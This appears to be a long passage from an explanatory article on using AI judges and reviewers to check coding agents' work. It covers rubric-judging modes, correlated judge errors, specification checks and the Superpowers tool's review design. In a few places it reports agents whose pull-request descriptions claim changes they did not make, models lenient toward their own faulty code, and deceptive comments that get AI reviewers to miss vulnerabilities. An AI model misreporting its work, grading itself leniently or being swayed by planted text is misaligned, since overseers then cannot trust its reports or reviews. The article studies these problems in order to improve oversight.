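The results do indirectly support giving intent more attention. Page's team sharply reduced requirements errors without improving the finished software's error rate, and the Shuttle contractor found many requirements problems by reading the documents closely. Both groups of checkers were new to the requirements and often read them before any code existed that could influence them. The same reviewers might have done just as well, or better, if they had also judged the code. For teams using AI agents, the better supported lesson is to have someone other than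 the agent work out what the requester wants, preferably before the agent starts coding.

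## Do AI judges score better one criterion at a time?

Teams that use coding agents often have another language model check the work. They can easily split the review by asking this AI judge about intent in one prompt and quality in another. This separates the two questions more cleanly than a person can, because a human reviewer who reads the pagination change twice remembers the first reading, while a new request to a model includes nothing from the last one unless somebody pastes it in. Researchers have compared asking about criteria together and separately on identical material, and neither is reliably more accurate. Separate requests do make a judge's verdicts on different criteria less alike, but very little of this research concerns whether the work did what somebody asked.

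The question arose from problems with earlier AI judges. In LLMBar, a set of test cases from 2023, judges chose between an answer that followed an instruction and a more appealing one that didn't, and many chose badly. In 2024, Hu and colleagues reported that judges confuse one quality criterion with another. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

### One request or several

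A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. In per-criterion judging, software sends the judge the work and one criterion, collects a verdict, then sends the work again with the next criterion. This is like giving each criterion to a different reviewer, except that all the reviewers have the same training and habits. In whole-rubric judging, the software sends the work once with all the criteria, and the judge returns a verdict on each.

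AI judges are used both to score all criteria together and to score them one at a time. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, puts the whole rubric in one request and collects a yes or no on each criterion, which avoids resending the conversation for each one. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a separate request for each criterion as the current default.

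A whole-rubric judge's verdicts can affect one another because a language model generates each word, or part of a word, based on all the text so far, including what it has just written. Suppose a judge has written that the infinite scroll is fast and tidy. When it then judges whether the change matches the request, that praise is part of its input and can make a second favourable verdict more likely. Telling the judge to treat each criterion independently doesn't remove the praise from its input. The other criteria in the prompt could also shift a verdict before the judge has written anything.

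Scoring each criterion in a separate request removes both influences, but a judge that answers only "does this match the request?" still sees the elegant code and may be more lenient because of it. The comparisons below didn't test the effect of hiding part of the work, because the judge saw the same work in both modes.

### The same items judged both ways

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Human annotators labeled which answer was better on each criterion. The researchers favored pairs where the labels conflicted, such as when one answer was more complete and the other more accurate. Four models judged the pairs in both modes.

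| Judge | Accuracy, open-ended questions | Accuracy, reasoning problems | Conflicts noticed, open-ended | Conflicts noticed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6% → 64.9% | 69.8% → 63.2% | 66.0% → 38.8% | 84.4% → 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% → 70.4% | 77.4% → 79.6% | 62.6% → 60.7% | 78.9% → 82.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% → 68.8% | 80.9% → 75.6% | 64.6% → 58.7% | 83.5% → 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% → 67.1% | 73.1% → 71.0% | 66.5% → 62.6% | 75.9% → 56.9% |

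(Each cell shows per-criterion judging first and whole-rubric judging second. A judge "notices" a conflict if it prefers different answers on at least one pair of criteria where the human labels also differ.)

Asking about all the criteria at once lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and raised it in three. In seven of the eight, the judges noticed a smaller share of conflicts. The more consistent effect is therefore that verdicts become more alike, and whether they also become less accurate depends on the model. GPT-5's accuracy rose by about two points on both kinds of question, but on the reasoning problems that is only about nine verdicts out of 425. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

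More uniform verdicts can look like an improvement. On the open-ended questions, o4-mini got every criterion right on 37% of items when given the whole rubric and 33% when given one criterion at a time, although its average accuracy was slightly lower with the whole rubric. This may be because about 31% of those items had no conflict in the human labels, and a judge that prefers the same answer on every criterion has a good chance of getting all of those right.

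Only the open-ended questions included a criterion close to specification fidelity. This criterion, completeness, covered whether an answer met the specific requirements in the prompt. The other four were visual grounding, factuality, expressiveness and clarity. Xiong and colleagues report the whole-rubric results as averages over all five criteria, so these results don't show whether verdicts on completeness got better or worse.

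They do give one example of a broken instruction. A user asked for a single ten-year age bracket for a man in a picture and a description of his hair. The first answer put him in his 30s but added unsupported remarks about "period attire". The second kept to what was visible but gave two brackets, "late 30s to early 40s". The annotators preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factuality, and o4-mini's choices matched theirs when it judged each criterion separately. When one request covered both criteria, o4-mini counted the two-bracket range against the second answer's factuality too, and preferred the first answer on both.

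In that example, a failure to follow the instruction affected the judgment of quality. With the infinite scroll, the worry is that good workmanship will hide a failure to follow the instruction. The same mechanism could cause either problem, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

### A larger test with newer judges

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found almost no overall difference between judging one criterion at a time and judging a whole rubric at once. They took 5,003 judgments with human labels from seven public benchmarks and sorted them into nine panels, including chemistry answers, medical chats, essays and casual dialogue. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) worked through them one criterion at a time, then again with whole rubrics eight days later.

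| Judge | Change in accuracy with whole rubrics, all nine panels | Change without the learners' essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points |

The first two gains come entirely from one panel of essays by English learners. All three judges had marked these essays much more harshly than the human raters did. When given the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini became less harsh and about six points more accurate, though Luna still matched the human rating only 20% of the time. Without that panel, none of the three changes is distinguishable from zero.

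Scoring one criterion at a time made a clear difference in four of the 27 combinations of judge and panel. Two were the gains on the essays. The other two were losses of 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the evidence for the gains is stronger than the evidence for the losses.

Small averages can hide a lot of changed verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict in the two modes on 24% of the judgments, Gemini on 12% and DeepSeek on 23%. Much of this was randomness, since sending a sample of the whole-rubric requests again changed 14%, 7% and 12% of the verdicts. On that sample, switching modes changed more verdicts than a rerun did, by about 10, 4 and 10 percentage points. So the mode does seem to affect individual verdicts, but the changes roughly cancel out in overall accuracy.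 (An unannounced model update during the eight days could also have contributed.)

Per-criterion judging needed nearly five times as many requests, but it cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanations that judges write, and they write some for every criterion in either mode.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports that the modes also disagree in smaller, open models. Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations against up to ten criteria each, and 89% of its individual verdicts matched across the two modes. The full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations, since a single mismatch makes a set differ. Randomness explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs in the same mode agreed at least 98% of the time. The paper then trains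 models to reproduce their separate verdicts when they judge all the criteria at once. This assumes that the separate verdicts are better, which a measure of consistency can't establish.

None of these panels was designed to compare judgments of whether work is what was wanted with judgments of whether it is well made. The chemistry panel checks whether an answer contains particular points, and the essay panel rates traits such as cohesion and vocabulary.

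The human labels may also hide some of the benefit of separate requests. On HelpSteer2, the panel of chatbot replies, the labels for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Correct replies may really be the helpful ones, but the raters may also have based both scores on the same general impression. If they did, a judge with the same habit would look more accurate than one that kept the criteria separate. The annotators for Multi-Crit considered one criterion at a time, which may partly explain why whole-rubric judging did worse there.

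### Do AI judges show a halo effect?

The halo effect in people is one reason to separate criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for it in 12 models that scored 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills, giving all five scores in one reply. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so the study used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's quality and each judge's harshness, then measured the correlation between what remained of the scores. The average correlation was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49.

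It is unclear whether AI judges show a stronger halo effect than trained human raters. In Sunkavalli's preregistered analysis, the judges narrowly appeared to show a stronger one, but the people had scored different essays, in English, on different traits. In a later check, the judges scored the same English essays as the people on the same traits.

| Essay set | Median AI judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
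|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human in either set. This reversed the result of the planned analysis, but Sunkavalli designed the check after seeing that result and considers the question unresolved. The measure is also sensitive to which raters the statistical model includes. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the AI judges.

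Six of the cheaper judges then scored 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with a separate request for each skill. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the best evidence that separate requests reduce the halo effect, though the test was unplanned. It doesn't show that the scores became more accurate, and some of the drop may be noise, because random variation between requests also makes scores less correlated. The skills were all aspects of writing, so the audit provides little evidence about whether polish affects judgments of intent.

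Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call the same problem "criteria entanglement", where a judge with several criteria gives them all similar scores. They tested this and four other biases by having a model alter answers to exploit a judge's weakness. For stories and role-play, they counted how often the altered version got a substantially higher score. Every judge was susceptible to these biases overall, and models trained to reason at length were often more susceptible. But the test measured whether someone can mislead a judge, so the results don't show whether separate prompts would help.

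Another of the five biases matters more for a split review. Li and colleagues argue that a judge with a rubric tends to overlook anything the rubric leaves out. Per-criterion prompts can deliberately strengthen this bias, as in Multi-Crit, where judges had to evaluate "strictly and exclusively" on the given criterion. A quality judge with that instruction should ignore the missing page buttons, however obvious their absence. A team that narrows its quality prompt this way therefore needs a reliable intent check, because it has told the quality judge to ignore intent failures.

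### When a second judge makes the same mistakes

A team could instead keep the review combined and add a second AI judge. How much that helps depends on whether the second judge catches what the first one missed.

Rao and Callison-Burch mainly studied "decision models", which choose from a list of permitted answers and write no explanation. They found that these models could often replace ordinary AI judges at far lower cost, but made many of the same errors, so combining the two kinds added little accuracy. These findings held in both judging modes.

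The judges tended to make the same mistakes as one decision model, Jev. On the panels with graded scales, the three ordinary judges gave 252 verdicts on the 84 questions where Jev was most confident in a wrong answer, and 96% of those verdicts repeated its answer. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 50% would have done so. That baseline is high because it allows for each judge's general tendency to give that wrong answer, for example by marking harshly. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of the errors.

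However, these were Jev's most confident errors, and some may not have been errors. Of the 72 that came from panels with several human raters, 62 were on questions where the raters had disagreed. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges still repeated its answer more often than the baseline predicts, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven panels and by 9 points on the other.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of such judges provides. Nine models from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of r, a panel of k judges provides as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the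 time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The same correlation can be used to estimate roughly how much a second judge would help. Suppose each of two AI judges misses 30% of wrong-problem errors, and the team investigates whenever either one objects. If their misses were independent, both would miss 9% of the errors. With a correlation of 0.391, both would miss about 17%. The second judge would then catch about 43% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 70%. That is still useful, though the team would also have to handle the second judge's false alarms. The 30% is invented and the correlation comes from a language test, so the real figures for code could be quite different.

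Using judges from different model families probably helps a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling products for online shops, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel's 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they did better than any single judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and neither a different model family nor a different style of prompt eliminated the shared errors. Asking the same model again with a reworded prompt therefore adds little independent evidence.

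A second judge should also not see the first judge's score. The subtitle of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) is "Prior Scores Compromise Evaluation Independence", and pasting an earlier verdict into a new request would let one score influence another, which separate requests are meant to prevent.

All these estimates are for judges that answer the same question. In a split review, the two judges answer different questions, so only one judge checks each question. If the intent judge accepts infinite scroll as pagination, the quality judge won't correct the mistake. A second intent judge would give the team another chance to catch it, but a smaller chance than the team might expect.

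## How well can AI reviewers tell whether work matches a request?

Extra intent judges are worth adding only if a single judge can often tell when work departs from a request. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well AI models compare code with a written description, which tests the specification fidelity part of intent validation. The models did badly. In two of the studies, they rejected between 20% and 92% of correct solutions, depending on the model and the prompt. In another, most models approved at least three quarters of the faulty work. Hardly any study tested the harder part of intent validation, which is working out what someone meant by an ambiguous request such as "could we paginate?"

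### Rejecting correct code

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet descriptions of short Python functions, each with a correct implementation, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The problems, about 700 in all, came from three public benchmarks: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, the models wrongly answered no for 20–48% of the solutions.

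Of two longer prompts, one also asked for an explanation, and the other asked for an explanation and corrected code. GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval solutions with the shorter prompt, 78% when it had to explain, and 89% when it also had to propose a fix. Gemini's and Claude's rejection rates changed much less.

None of the code in this test was faulty, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored perfectly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026), a larger study by the same researchers, paired each correct solution with a faulty one. It also used a newer Claude model and added two smaller open models. The HumanEval results show both kinds of error, rejecting correct code and approving faulty code.

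| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% / 2% | 59% / 0% | 73% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% / 2% | 34% / 1% | 36% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% / 9% | 23% / 7% | 34% / 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% / 17% | 87% / 7% | 84% / 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% / 7% | 31% / 15% | 49% / 5% |

(Each cell shows the share of correct solutions rejected, then the share of faulty solutions accepted.)

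Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it made Mistral more lenient. Asking for both an explanation and a fix produced more false alarms than the yes-or-no prompt for all five models on all three benchmarks. The added false alarms can far outnumber the extra faults caught. On MBPP, asking for both cut the number of faulty solutions that GPT-4o approved from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct ones it rejected from 184 to 451.

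In these prompts the model gives its verdict before its explanation, so writing the explanation can't be what leads it to reject the code. Jin and Chen think that asking for a fix leads the model to assume the code needs one, and they call the result over-correction. They sorted the reasons given in 4,190 wrongful rejections. In almost half, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an example of an input that would fail. In another 14% it said the code broke a requirement that wasn't in the description, in 13% it reported a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" was needed), and in 12% it misread the description.

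The explanations were not much help in spotting bad verdicts. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected the code while explaining that the code was fine. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually approved code while listing defects in it. When models rejected faulty code, they named the right type of bug only 38–75% of the time.

The exact rates deserve little weight. With a yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the first study and 26% in the second. The functions were also short, the descriptions were precise, and all the models are now old.

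### Remedies for over-correction

The 2025 study tested two alternative prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One told the model to list everything the description required, then check the code against each item. The other told it to summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 72% of correct code with the list and 85% with the comparison, up from 52%. The paper reports the gain from the list as 61 percentage points, but it is about 20. Each prompt helped in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

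The comparison prompt is appealing for checking intent because the model has to state what it expects before it describes the code. But this experiment used only correct code, so the prompts may just have made the models more likely to approve any code.

The 2026 study tested a different remedy on correct and faulty code. Whenever a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, the researchers ran the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed, they generally overturned the rejection. The average false alarm rate fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, while the miss rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

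That is a large improvement, but it depended on the benchmark's own tests. A team that already has tests it trusts could run them without asking a model first. Tests are also least likely to exist where the request was misunderstood. If nobody wrote a test for page buttons, a version with infinite scroll instead will pass the tests.

### Writing checks from a specification

Current agents can write checks that a computer runs, which should be more reliable than reading the code and giving an opinion. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ImpossibleBench's) tested this ability on 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python projects. Each task gave an agent one requirement, the project's code, and a reference implementation. The agent had to write a set of test inputs and a check that would work for any valid input.

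The researchers then ran each check on several implementations. One violated the requirement in a way the project's own tests had missed. The others satisfied it, but some differed from the reference in code that the requirement didn't cover. A check counted as faithful only if it rejected the faulty implementation and accepted all the others.

One task involves a function in astropy, a library for astronomers, that checks the user's choice of cosmology (a model of how the universe expands). The function must raise a TypeError, Python's standard error for the wrong kind of value, unless the value is a string, a cosmology object, or the empty value None. The faulty version also accepts numbers, so a user who enters 2.5 gets 2.5 back instead of an error. None of the project's tests use a number as input.

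GPT-5.6-sol wrote a faithful check for this task. The check tested invalid values as well as None, a real cosmology object, and several strings, including one that names no real cosmology. It required a TypeError for the invalid values and accepted any result for the other inputs, because the requirement doesn't cover them. A stricter check might have required a particular error message or a particular response to the unknown name. It would still have caught the faulty version, but it could also have rejected code that met the requirement.

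Agents often wrote checks that were too strict, too weak, or both.

| Agent's model | Missed the violation | Rejected a sound implementation | Wrote a faithful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35% | 21% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33% | 27% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 26% | 15% | 63% |

The table also shows that ranking reviewers by detections alone is misleading. GPT-5.6-sol caught the violation in 82% of tasks and GLM-5.3 in 74%, but GPT-5.6-sol also rejected sound work more often, and the two wrote faithful checks about equally often.

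Poor choice of test inputs explained at most 33–42% of each agent's failures. More often, the check required the wrong result. Another experiment suggests that seeing faulty code can contribute to this. On 100 of the tasks, the researchers gave agents the faulty implementation as the reference. Although the agents were told to follow the requirement rather than the code, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 caught the violation in 33% of these tasks, down from 66% when it saw the correct version, and its checks rejected the correct version in 31%, up from 4%.

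This is a serious problem for intent review, because a reviewer normally has the agent's work in front of it. If the page scrolls, a check based on the code will treat scrolling as correct. Writing the checks before seeing the code would avoid this, but the checks can still be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write sets of tests from the specification alone, and correct code written by people passed only 30–56% of the sets. Individual tests are more reliable than this figure suggests, because one bad test is enough to fail a whole set. Still, a team that relied on these sets would reject a lot of good work.

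SpecGuardBench is also easier than real intent review in one respect, because each requirement is a specific statement from the documentation. Its violations depart subtly from those statements, and most are closer to ordinary faults than to solving the wrong problem. A missing set of page buttons might be easier to detect than a number that a type check fails to catch, if the reviewer knows the requester wanted buttons.

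### Reviewing finished work

Cuadron and Gupta also had ten current models review finished code. Each reviewed 2,180 implementations, half of them faulty, and could write and run its own tests. An agent had submitted each faulty implementation as finished, and the researchers paired it with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request.

Seven of the reviewers, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the faulty work. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct work. No reviewer was good at distinguishing faulty work from correct work. When given a pair with one of each, even the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, judged both correctly only 19% of the time.

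Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and reviewers perform as they did in this experiment. GPT-6 Astra would reject about 60 of the faulty changes, and Opus 5.5 only 23. But Astra would also reject about 526 sound changes, compared with 70 for Opus 5.5. Only about one in ten of Astra's rejections would be right, the same rate as rejecting changes at random. About a quarter of Opus 5.5's rejections would be right, but it would miss 77 faulty changes.

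The newer Claude models were lenient, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected at least a quarter of correct solutions in the over-correction studies. The newer models could run the code, and they were reviewing changes to whole projects. The faulty work was also harder to spot, because the agent that wrote each piece had already accepted it. Over-correction therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of AI reviewers, and a team can't assume that its own reviewer will lean towards rejecting work.

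There is less evidence from real pull requests. In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) read all 500 pull requests in SWE-bench Verified by hand and compared them with the issues they were supposed to resolve. They found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%), including 22 that did more than the issue described. They built a checker with three specialised AI agents, each looking for one kind of mismatch. A fourth agent combined their findings, and a final step checked the result against the code. On two other collections of pull requests, the checker's yes-or-no verdicts were up to 92% accurate, and it beat every simpler method they tried.

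That result may not be as far ahead of the others as it sounds, because a checker that never reported a mismatch would be right 86% of the time if mismatches were as rare in those collections as in SWE-bench Verified. The AI agents doing the checking also had an advantage over reviewers. Some pull requests counted as mismatches because a later one had to repair them, and the agents could look for those later pull requests, which don't exist yet when a reviewer has to decide.

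Wang and colleagues offer some support for splitting up the work. A checker with one long prompt examined a pull request that somebody had accidentally linked to the wrong issue. It described the two as "entirely unrelated" in its reasoning, but chose the label for a change that does too much. The specialised agents avoided this mistake. However, they divided intent validation into smaller questions rather than separating it from quality verification, and they did more work than the single-prompt checker.

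*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which also uses real pull requests, reports that review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, found about 40% of the issues in a set drawn from human reviews. Human reviewers comment mostly on maintainability, so this result probably reflects quality verification more than intent validation.

### Does running the program help?

A reviewer that only reads code can guess wrong about what the code does. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 could see the relevant tests but not run them, and one of its main failures was assuming how a function behaved without tracing it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) adds that code style can sway methods that don't run the code. Running the code avoids both problems but requires setting up an environment for each project.

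Running tests helps a reviewer only if the tests can distinguish correct work from faulty work. The reviewers that Cuadron and Gupta studied ran their own working tests in 94–98% of reviews and still performed badly. Depending on the reviewer, those tests passed the correct implementation and failed the faulty one in only 2–13% of pairs. Because nearly every review included tests, the experiment can't show how much worse the reviewers would have done without them.

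*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a more disciplined method. A model writes a test from the issue and the proposed change, and the system runs it on the code before and after the change. A useful test should fail before and pass after. In one case from the web framework Django, uploaded files were getting inconsistent access permissions. The test failed on the old code, which gave a temporary file the permission 0600 instead of 0644, and passed on the new code. The system correctly accepted the change without asking a reviewer. When a test is inconclusive, a small model decides using the test results. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which independently checked evidence of this kind helped weaker reviewers.

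The method proves that the change did something, but not that the requester wanted it. In the Django example, the test's notes cite the patch as the source of the value 0644. A test based on the memes page patch in the same way might check that more memes load when the visitor scrolls down. That test would fail on the old page and pass on the new one, so the infinite scroll would pass the check.

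### Should the reviewer see the author's explanation?

Agents usually describe their changes, and most of these descriptions seem to match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found serious inconsistencies in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. In the most common kind, the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made. But a description can match the code and still misrepresent the request, as it did when the agent called its infinite scroll "pagination".

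Security research shows that text in and around code can affect AI reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one, researchers added notes to code, such as a claim that an earlier analysis had marked it safe. All eight models were susceptible, and the notes mainly changed how readily models flagged code rather than how well they told safe code from unsafe. In another, attackers rewrote the text around pull requests until automated reviewers missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. A third found that removing unverifiable comments from the code protected reviewers better than telling them to distrust the comments. However, a test with 100 samples found no significant effect of misleading comments on leading models.

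These experiments concerned security, and in some of them the text was deliberately deceptive. An honest agent that has misread a request will write a sincere explanation, which could be just as persuasive. None of the studies compared how well reviewers judge whether work met the request with and without the author's explanation.

Hiding the agent's explanation from the reviewer also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues had their checker start from the pull request's description because comparing two pieces of prose is easier than inferring a purpose from hundreds of lines of code. Their pull requests came from established projects, where the description was usually written by a person explaining what they were trying to do. With an agent's work, a sensible compromise would be to show the reviewer the original request and the running program first, record a verdict, and only then reveal the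 agent's explanation. This is untested, but it would at least keep the agent's wording from influencing the first verdict.

### A fresh context or a different model

Telling an agent to check its own work is an unreliable substitute for a review. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a standing instruction to do so changed accuracy on a set of command-line tasks by between −2.4 and +8.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Many teams therefore ask the model to review the work in a new session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes this from using a different model. A new session removes the conversation in which the agent settled on its interpretation of the request, but not whatever in the model's training made that interpretation likely.

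Song compared reviews by a fresh Claude session with reviews by GPT-5.4 on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Neither reviewer did significantly better, and the fresh session was not significantly better than a review in the original conversation.

The two models found partly different errors. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 57% of the planted errors between them, while two fresh Claude reviews found 43%. The mixed pair may have done better simply because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many errors as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on the items where all the reviews succeeded). The Claude results also varied widely, with 56, 37 and 29 errors found in three runs, and Song could not check them against the model's original output.

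Only one of Song's five types of error, missing functionality, looks much like a failure to meet a request. Claude found 19% of these errors and GPT-5.4 found 21%, even though GPT-5.4 had the original request and Claude didn't. Perhaps each item's purpose was obvious from the item itself, although on the memes page the code's obvious purpose is the wrong one.

Cuadron and Gupta provide the clearest evidence that models are more lenient with their own work. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own faulty implementations but only 37–52% of other models'. They had no conversation history or author label, so a fresh context didn't prevent this. They were also less likely to reject their own correct work, which suggests that they were more lenient with their own work overall, rather than failing to notice particular mistakes. Three of the other seven reviewers also accepted more of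 their own faulty work, by 4 to 15 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear difference.

Using a different model is therefore a reasonable precaution, though judges from different model families still share many errors. Changing the model also doesn't give the reviewer any new information about what the requester wanted. A reviewer with a fresh context can have even less information, because it won't see the request unless somebody passes it on. In one widely used coding tool, a reviewer had to work without its task description.

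## What happened when a coding tool split its review and then merged it?

The reviewer that had to work without its task description belongs to Superpowers, a free set of written instructions that tell coding agents how to plan, build and review software. Jesse Vincent and colleagues at the company Prime Radiant develop it. It is widely used. In August 2026, GitHub's *Superpowers* page showed 271,100 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark.

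In December 2025 the project replaced its single code reviewer with two, one for the specification and one for quality. It merged them back into one in June 2026, which cut time and cost by about 15%, and Vincent reports that the results were just as good. This is the most direct practical test of a split review, because the same developers ran the same workflow both ways. But their evaluations were small and may have contained few cases where the agent solved the wrong problem.

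### Two reviewers in sequence

In Superpowers, the agent first asks what the user is trying to do and writes a specification for them to approve. The agent then turns the specification into a plan of small tasks. A coordinating agent hands these tasks to subagents, which are fresh model sessions that start with only what the coordinator gives them.

Before version 4, one code review followed each task. Vincent announced the split on the blog Massively Parallel Procrastination, and the new loop worked like this:

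1. A subagent writes the code for one task and tests it.
2. A specification reviewer compares the change with the plan and reports anything missing or extra.
3. If there is a problem, the first subagent fixes it and the specification reviewer looks again.
4. Once the specification reviewer approves, a quality reviewer examines the code.
5. The subagent fixes any quality problems, and the quality reviewer looks again until it approves.

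The order makes sense, since there is little point in tidying an infinite scroll that is about to be replaced with pages. But the first reviewer worked from the plan, so it checked only specification fidelity, which is one part of intent validation. If the plan itself had called for infinite scroll, the reviewer should have approved it.

The two jobs also overlapped for at least part of this period. *Code Quality Reviewer Prompt Template* (董灵辛Dennis, 2026) reproduces the project's plan for revising both reviewers' instructions. Until that revision, the quality reviewer's template also covered whether the code followed its plan. The new version included an instruction not to check this again, because a separate reviewer already had.

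The same revision changed how the specification reviewer should treat the other agent's report. The old instructions included the statement that the agent had "finished suspiciously quickly", whether or not it had. The new instructions were just to treat the report as unverified and compare it with the diff.

### Reviewing plans before any code exists

By March 2026, Superpowers also had separate reviewers for the specification and the plan themselves, and these were proving expensive. According to Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers v5.0.4* (2026), a reviewer might force another round of revisions because one section was less detailed than another. Reviewing a complex specification could use more tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) than writing it. Vincent first told the reviewers to report only problems that would cause real trouble during the build.

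Version 5.0.6 then dropped these reviewers. Instead, the agent that wrote the document used a short checklist to look for placeholders, contradictions, ambiguity, and anything that didn't match the request. The announcement, which Claude wrote at Vincent's request, describes a test of five versions with five trials each, in which plans scored the same for quality with or without the separate review. According to the release notes, *obra/superpowers v5.0.6*, the separate reviews added about 25 minutes, roughly doubling the total time. Self-review took about 30 seconds and caught three to five bugs per run, similar to the separate reviews.

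This is reasonable evidence that the separate reviewers weren't worth 25 minutes, though neither account explains how anyone scored the plans. A coarse scale could give identical scores to plans that differed in ways a user would care about.

An agent reviewing its own work is also better at catching some bugs than others. Claude reports that the old reviewers most often caught placeholders, such as "TBD" or a task described only as similar to another, and an agent can find those in its own writing. It is much less likely to notice that it has misread a request, though a separate reviewer with only the finished plan might do no better.

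Version 5.0.6 left the two code reviewers in place, on the grounds that they served a different purpose.

### One reviewer, two verdicts

The merger came out of an effort to make Superpowers cheaper. In June 2026 Vincent had a few days' access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and used it to analyse thousands of past sessions. The analysis showed that reviewers spent a lot of effort finding the changes they were supposed to review, so a script now prepared the diff for them. One evening Vincent asked Fable to cut another 15% overnight, and separately suggested to colleagues that they try combining the two reviewers. By morning Fable had come up with the same idea and tested it.

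Massively Parallel Procrastination's *Superpowers 6* gives these savings on the project's own evaluations:

| Change | Time saved | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the diff in advance | about 10% | about 10% |
| Merging the two reviewers | about 15% | about 15% |
| All the changes together | about 50% | about 60% |

If the first two savings multiply, they come to about 24%, less than half of the total. Much of the rest probably came from shorter reports and from using cheaper models for simple tasks. The version 6 notes in Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026) give a slightly more cautious total, a token saving of almost 50%, with the caveat that the figures won't hold for every kind of work.

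The merged reviewer reads a task's diff once and returns separate verdicts on whether it meets the specification and on its quality. Tessl's *Subagent-Driven Development*, a copy of the version 6 instructions, gives an invented example in which an agent omits a progress report required by the specification, adds an unrequested output option, and writes the number 100 directly into the code where a named constant would be clearer. The reviewer reports all three problems together, another agent fixes them, and the reviewer approves the result.

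That takes two reviews and one round of fixes. Under version 4, the specification reviewer would have raised the first two problems and checked the fixes before the quality reviewer raised the third. The whole process would have taken four reviews and two rounds of fixes. When the work is right the first time, the merger saves only one review.

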